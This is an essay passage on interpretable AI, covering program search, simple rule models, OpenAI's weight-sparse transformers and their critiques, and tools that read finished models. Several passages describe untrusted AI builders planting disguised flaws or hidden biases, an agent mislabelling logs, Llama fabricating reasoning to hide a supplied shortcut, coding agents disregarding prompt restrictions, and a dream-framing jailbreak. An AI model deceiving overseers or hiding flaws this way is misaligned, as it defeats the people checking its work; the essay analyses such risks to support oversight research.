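Program search applies the same idea to mathematics and engineering. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) keeps a collection of programs and prompts a language model with a few good ones to write a better one. A separate evaluator runs each new program and scores the result, and the best programs become examples for later rounds. Most attempts fail, but the evaluator rejects them.

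One problem given to FunSearch was to find as many points as possible in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line. The best previous answer had 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a program that found 512. Those points form 130,816 pairs, and for each pair there is exactly one further point that would complete a line. A computer can quickly confirm that none of those points is in the set, so people can know the answer is right without trusting the language model or reading its program.

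AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches over larger programs. It produced a short function for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which the company says recovers 0.7% of its computing resources on average. The company says it preferred this function to a neural network partly because engineers could read the code, debug it and predict what it would do.

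An engineer can read a program without knowing why it works. The scheduling function compares a machine's free memory with its free processing power, and an engineer can work out its score for any machine by hand. But the formula may beat others because of the mix of jobs that Google runs, which the code doesn't describe. So the engineer could predict the program's next decision, but not whether its decisions will still be good after the jobs change.

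Search also needs an evaluator that can score every candidate. Such evaluators exist for schedules and sets of points, but nobody has one for whether an agent acted honestly.

### Where simple models are accurate enough

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for simple models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that many different models can often fit a dataset with almost the same accuracy, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large, it probably contains some simple models, so a developer should look for one before accepting an opaque model. In her example, three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret.

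This argument works best when the outcome is uncertain even to someone who knows all the recorded facts. Nine facts about a defendant don't determine what he will do over the next two years, so a more complicated model can extract little more from them. Kumar and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since six language models of very different ability wrote rule sets whose average errors differed by at most 1.5 points. But they mainly compared the rule sets with other readable models, so the experiment doesn't show how much more accurate an opaque model would have been.

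Language tasks are different because the text usually contains the answer, but finding it takes a lot of knowledge. Aug-Linear's 5-point gap to BERT and the Text Bottleneck Model's 19.5-point gap on fake news suggest this. Gao and colleagues cite Rudin in arguing that interpretability and performance need not conflict, but they also say simple transparent models were not enough for complex language tasks.

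Size is part of the difficulty for a general assistant. If it has to answer a million unrelated questions, each with 1,000 possible answers, it must store about 10 bits per question, or 10 million bits in total. A rule of 100 characters holds at most 800 bits, so the assistant would need at least 12,500 rules for these facts alone. Even a large Rashomon set can't contain a model too small to store what the task requires.

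Rudin's argument also gives no reason to expect a short rule set for a coding agent, which may meet a new kind of file or instruction at any step. The argument is much stronger for narrow decisions that an agent makes repeatedly, such as which log files to delete.

### Planting a flaw in a simple model

If the builder is opaque, the developer has to consider whether it might insert a flaw on purpose. Suppose it writes a rule that refuses loan applicants with two or more missed payments unless they work for one particular company. If nobody in the training data works there, the exception doesn't affect the rule's score, and CLIPPER's automatic test would accept it. A loan officer reading a dozen rules would probably ask why one of them mentioned that company. The same exception would be much harder to find in a network with billions of parameters.

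The advantage shrinks as the product grows or becomes harder to read. A builder could hide one false value among Aug-Linear's 108,800 phrases, or an exception inside a long text pattern. It could also write a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake. For example, a script meant to keep the logs of failed runs might search only for "FAILED" when some failures are recorded as "ERROR". A reviewer might miss the flaw, and one who found it couldn't tell whether it was deliberate.

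Rudin's argument also implies a risk when the builder is untrusted. If a thousand simple models are equally accurate, the builder can choose whichever one serves its purposes, and accuracy tests won't reveal this. For example, two loan models might make the same number of mistakes but refuse different people. A reviewer could find every rule in the chosen model reasonable and still miss the bias, because the reviewer never sees how the builder chose between models.

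A developer can reduce that freedom by asking several unrelated models to build the classifier, or by deciding in advance how to choose between equally accurate ones. With enough tabular data, the developer may not need a language model. With 2,000 examples, the conventional search had the lowest error in the table above, and its code is short enough for people to check. Where the language model is better, a reviewer could still compare its rules with those from the search and examine the cases where they disagree.

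Builders already deviate from their instructions for more ordinary reasons. When Kumar and colleagues gave the whole task to general-purpose coding agents, several tried to download and run existing rule-learning programs, even though the prompts discouraged it. The researchers detected and corrected the runs where an agent had used one.

The most practical use of this approach for the coding agent that deletes log files would be to take the deletion decision away from it. The agent could write a script that deletes logs after 30 days but keeps those from failed runs. A person would read the script, test it on old logs, including some recorded as "ERROR", and approve it. The agent would then lose permission to delete logs any other way. The reviewer would have one short program to check instead of thousands of deletions, each with its own written reasons. The agent would still decide what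 to record in the logs, so it could label a failed run as a success before the script ran.

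## OpenAI's weight-sparse models and the price developers would pay

A short script can handle a narrow job such as deleting old logs, but not most of what a language model does. For the rest, a developer could try to make the network's own computation readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, training language models in which almost every weight is zero. A weight sets how strongly one part of a network affects another, so a zero weight means there is no connection.

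In an ordinary (dense) network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and usually responds to many unrelated things. Many researchers suspect that dense networks hold more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. A neuron with few connections has less scope for this, so training should push it towards a single concept. Weight-sparse models have no preset list of concepts, and people can only label what the neurons represent after training. But the design addresses the computation in the layers before the concept layer, which Steerling-8B leaves uninterpreted.

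### Nine connections that close a string

The models resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, and were trained on Python code. Most have eight layers. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

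The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Circuits in a sparse model were roughly one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted text equally well.

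The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can check every step. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

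Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers saw that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the model would then close a nested list wrongly. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than most studies of concept layers provide, because the researchers used the circuit to find a failure they had not seen before.

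These examples are favourable, though. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day working out each one by hand. The parts of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which this task uses nine. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the components left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

Sparsity doesn't turn the nodes into yes-or-no concepts either. One node in the bracket circuit takes three levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. When the researchers restricted every node in a circuit to two values, performance generally suffered more in the circuits of sparser models. Sparser weights shrink the circuit but can leave more of the meaning in the size of each node's value, as with soft concepts.

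### Small circuits that the model may not use

A pruning method that searches for the smallest working circuit may find one that the full model never used. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, as OpenAI had found. But Drori also invented a nonsense task where the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although there was no reason to expect the model to have learned this rule. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

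A second test used sentences with two names, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Drori ran the search 100 times from different starting points. It often found only a circuit that failed when both people had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of those cases right. An auditor who relied on such a circuit would therefore wrongly expect the model to fail in those cases.

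Drori blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Most of these tests also set deleted parts to zero, whereas OpenAI froze them at their average values. Drori thinks OpenAI's approach may give more faithful circuits of about 100 nodes. The bracket result holds up fairly well against this criticism because the predicted failure occurred in the full model, not just the pruned one.

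Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks. They switched off one weight at a time, had a language model write a rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The rule held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small dense model. That is a big improvement, but most of the sparse model's nonzero weights still lack a short description that works. Even among the weights with the largest effects, only about a quarter passed.

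Comparing two models is harder still. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse models of about 416 million parameters to predict steps in simple proofs. The connections in the circuits they extracted from a dense and a sparse model sometimes overlapped little more than expected by chance. The overlap in attention heads looked high until they broke ties between equally rated heads at random. A regulator who asked whether a new model still used the approved mechanism could therefore get a yes or a no, depending on the method.

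### A hundred to a thousand times the compute

Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and use as dense models of comparable capability. This is partly because an H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but about 60 trillion in its other units. A program that skips scattered zeros has to use those other units, which are about 16 times slower. The training method also computes updates for all the weights, including those it is about to set to zero.

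Better software could make weight-sparse models more efficient, but the researchers argue that even purpose-built chips could not make them as efficient as dense ones, because routing each weight separately takes extra space on the chip. They write that sparse models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities." They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, roughly a hundredth of Steerling-8B's parameter count. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as a problem.

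A different kind of sparsity seems to require far fewer resources. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits how many neurons can be active instead of how many weights can be nonzero. Its five-layer model writes children's stories with 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active at a time. Another language model described a sample of neurons and then used the descriptions to predict when they would fire. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

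The dense model had 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. Working out which of the 8,192 neurons fire takes eight times as much arithmetic as the dense model's first step, but the second step involves only eight neurons. If the software skips the rest, the 8,192-neuron layers need about four times as much arithmetic in total as the dense model's. That increase is small compared with a factor of 100, but a result from a model this small is weak evidence of the increase at 8 billion parameters, and the attention layers stay dense.

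*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports making a finished model's attention sparse without raising its loss, which avoids repeating pretraining. A developer can also leave the dense model in service and use sparsity only to study it. OpenAI's team tried this with "bridges", learned translations between each layer of a dense model and the matching layer of a sparse one. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" value and translated the change back, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other kind of quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. This approach keeps the dense model's speed, but the explanation of that model is only as good as the translation.

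### How far behind a developer would fall

A developer would care less about the compute itself than about the delay it causes. If competitors' effective compute grows by a factor g each year, a developer that needs m times as much compute for the same capability is behind by

delay = ln m / ln g

years. The table assumes that g is 4, which is an invented but not extravagant figure.

| Compute needed for the same capability | Delay behind competitors |
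|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 13 days |
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 4 times | 1 year |
| 100 times | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 5 years |

A delay of 13 days would hardly matter to most customers, but after more than three years the developer would be selling a model that its competitors had already replaced. Nobody has measured where Steerling-8B's design would fall in the table.

A developer that trains one readable model has to pay the extra cost again for its successor. The delay stays constant only if m does, and if m grows with scale, the developer falls further behind with every generation. Running the model also costs more, because a sparse model needs the extra compute for every answer. A company that spends $1 billion a year on running a dense model would have to spend at least $100 billion a year to offer the same service.

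The strongest part of the competitive argument is that a competitor can train an ordinary model and study it afterwards. If the competitor's tools for studying it are good enough to satisfy customers and regulators, the developer that built legibility into its model gains no advantage from the extra expense.

### Reading an ordinary model afterwards

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, developed at the research organisation Transluce. An encoder reads the activity in one middle layer of a finished model and reduces it to 16 active concepts per token, out of 32,768. A decoder, a lightly modified copy of the same model, uses those concepts to answer a question such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?" without access to the original activity.

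The design applies a concept bottleneck to the explanation instead of the decision. The researchers trained the encoder and decoder by having the decoder predict the next stretch of a web page from the concepts, which requires no labels. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user.

The version used for most tests passed 72 million tokens through the encoder, while Steerling-8B's main run used 1.2 trillion. The tool needs a finished model to read, in this case Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but a competitor already has one. Adding the tool takes thousands of times less text than pretraining again.

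In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama for prime numbers that it could not give unaided and supplied the answers as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to make up a clever calculation. The decoder revealed the hint more often, although it did best when the researchers removed the 16-concept limit and let it read Llama's activity directly. In another experiment, they got Llama to give dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. When asked what Llama was thinking about, the decoder identified the harmful action in about half the cases, while every alternative method did so in fewer than 30%.

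A reader that misses half the cases can help an investigator, but it isn't enough to certify that a model is safe. The concept limit sometimes hides what a reviewer is looking for, and removing that limit more than tripled the detection rate for a more complicated trick. More training of the same kind may not solve the problem, because the quality of the concepts stopped improving much after about 100 million tokens.

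The tool's explanations of Llama's reasons are harder to check than its descriptions of topics. When Llama refuses harmful requests, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder named legal liability about half the time. As evidence for this, the researchers note that a concept related to law was among the most active in 48 of 50 refusals. The concept's description covers full stops, "legal or formal contexts", responsibility and references to future events, so it could fit a great deal of text. Even a precise match would show only that Llama represented the law, not that the law was why it refused. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Llama's reasons for refusing are difficult to test directly.

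They have better support in a case about arithmetic. Llama often rates 9.11 as larger than 9.9, and the encoder detected concepts related to dates in more than 90% of such comparisons. Earlier work had shown that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which is causal evidence that reading the concepts alone cannot provide.

Ordinary models may be less tangled than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a dense model's neurons describe its computation as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder does. Shani's *From Found to Designed* (2026) classes Anthropic's 2026 paper, *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, among the methods that look for meaningful directions in a finished model, in this case directions that can be put into words. Ruling out an influence that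 the model can't put into words would take another tool.

### The case for designing concepts in

Shani, a researcher at Tel Aviv University, argues that developers should design concepts into a model, as they do memory or attention, rather than look for them after training. Looking for them afterwards requires no change to the model's architecture, but it offers "the weakest guarantee that what is found is what is actually there". For instance, when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random start, only some of its features reappear, so an auditor could get a different list of concepts from an unchanged model.

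That is a good argument against relying on a single discovered list, but building concepts in may not solve the problem. Shani concedes that a model may still merely correlate with a concept in its architecture instead of representing it. The leakage in small classifiers and the rare concepts that didn't respond to steering in Steerling-8B are examples of this gap. Shani also points out that developers can introduce concepts more cheaply outside the architecture, such as through the training objective, although the resulting model stays opaque.

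Guide Labs and Goodfire also want developers to aim for legibility during training. Guide Labs uses a concept layer, while Goodfire uses tools that guide what an ordinary architecture learns. Both companies would gain if developers decided that ordinary training was no longer good enough. That is a reason to want outside groups to check their results, though it doesn't make the companies wrong.

OpenAI's own assessment of sparse models is restrained. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the post that accompanied the research, the company calls the project "a very ambitious bet". It says that reverse engineering a model's computation "has so far been less immediately useful" than reading its chain of thought, though it also calls relying fully on chain of thought "a brittle strategy". A developer with a limited safety budget could reasonably conclude that it should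 first work to keep chains of thought readable and treat sparse models as research.

The researchers' deeper concern is that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". A developer could then accept all the drawbacks of sparsity and still get a circuit with a million connections that nobody can understand as a whole, even though each connection is clear. Their most optimistic answer is to have other AI systems interpret such circuits, but people would then depend on systems they can't fully check.

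### What could change the balance

No frontier developer appears to use a concept layer or weight-sparse training in a frontier model. But developers do sometimes give up efficiency to keep their models legible. OpenAI says it limited the looped layers in Astra to keep the written reasoning readable. The competitive argument is therefore wrong if it claims that developers will never make this trade, but it is more convincing as a claim about how much efficiency they will give up.

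The simplest change would be to lower the cost. If a readable layer made a model only 5% more expensive, a developer might add one for its own benefit, because engineers could find faults faster. Sparse activations and a concept layer with a residual are more plausible ways to get the cost that low than sparse weights, which are expensive partly because of how chips are physically laid out. But a layer could also be cheap because the model hardly uses it, and reading it would then reveal little about the model.

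Rules could give developers a reason to spend more on legibility, but the mortgage rules that Amodei mentions cover only narrow decisions, and no audit or procurement rule appears to require a frontier developer to build a legible architecture. One practical obstacle is that, according to Shani, no benchmark can yet compare concept layers, training objectives and interpretation after training on the same scale. A government that wanted to buy the more legible of two models would therefore have no agreed way to choose.

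A buyer's test that rewarded the smallest circuits could do harm, because it would encourage developers to use the kind of pruning that produced a tidy circuit for Drori's nonsense task. In a better test, readers would predict how the full model behaves on new cases kept secret from the developer, much as OpenAI's researchers predicted their model's behavior on long lists.

Developers could also use the weight-sparse design only for a few critical components. If a checker normally uses a thousandth of the main model's compute, making it sparse would add about 10% to total compute if it then needed 100 times more, and would double the total if it needed 1,000 times more. Gao and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which a sparse model is bridged to a dense one and trained only on a narrow range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. They think this could support a safety case. But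 a model with tens of millions of nonzero parameters may be too weak to recognise a capable agent's deception, which is much harder than matching quotation marks.

Developers could also agree to all accept the extra compute that legible designs require. Kokotajlo has called for an industry standard on monitorability, but no existing agreement appears to commit frontier developers to a legible architecture. Such an agreement would remove the disadvantage of adopting one alone, and it would be far easier to keep if the extra compute were small. At the growth rate in the table, a developer that secretly broke the agreement would gain 13 days if the legible design required 5% more compute, but more than three years if it required 100 times as much, which would tempt almost any developer. Inspectors could easily confirm that a model contains a concept layer, but they would also have to measure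 how much of its output passes through that layer, and repeat the measurement after every round of training.
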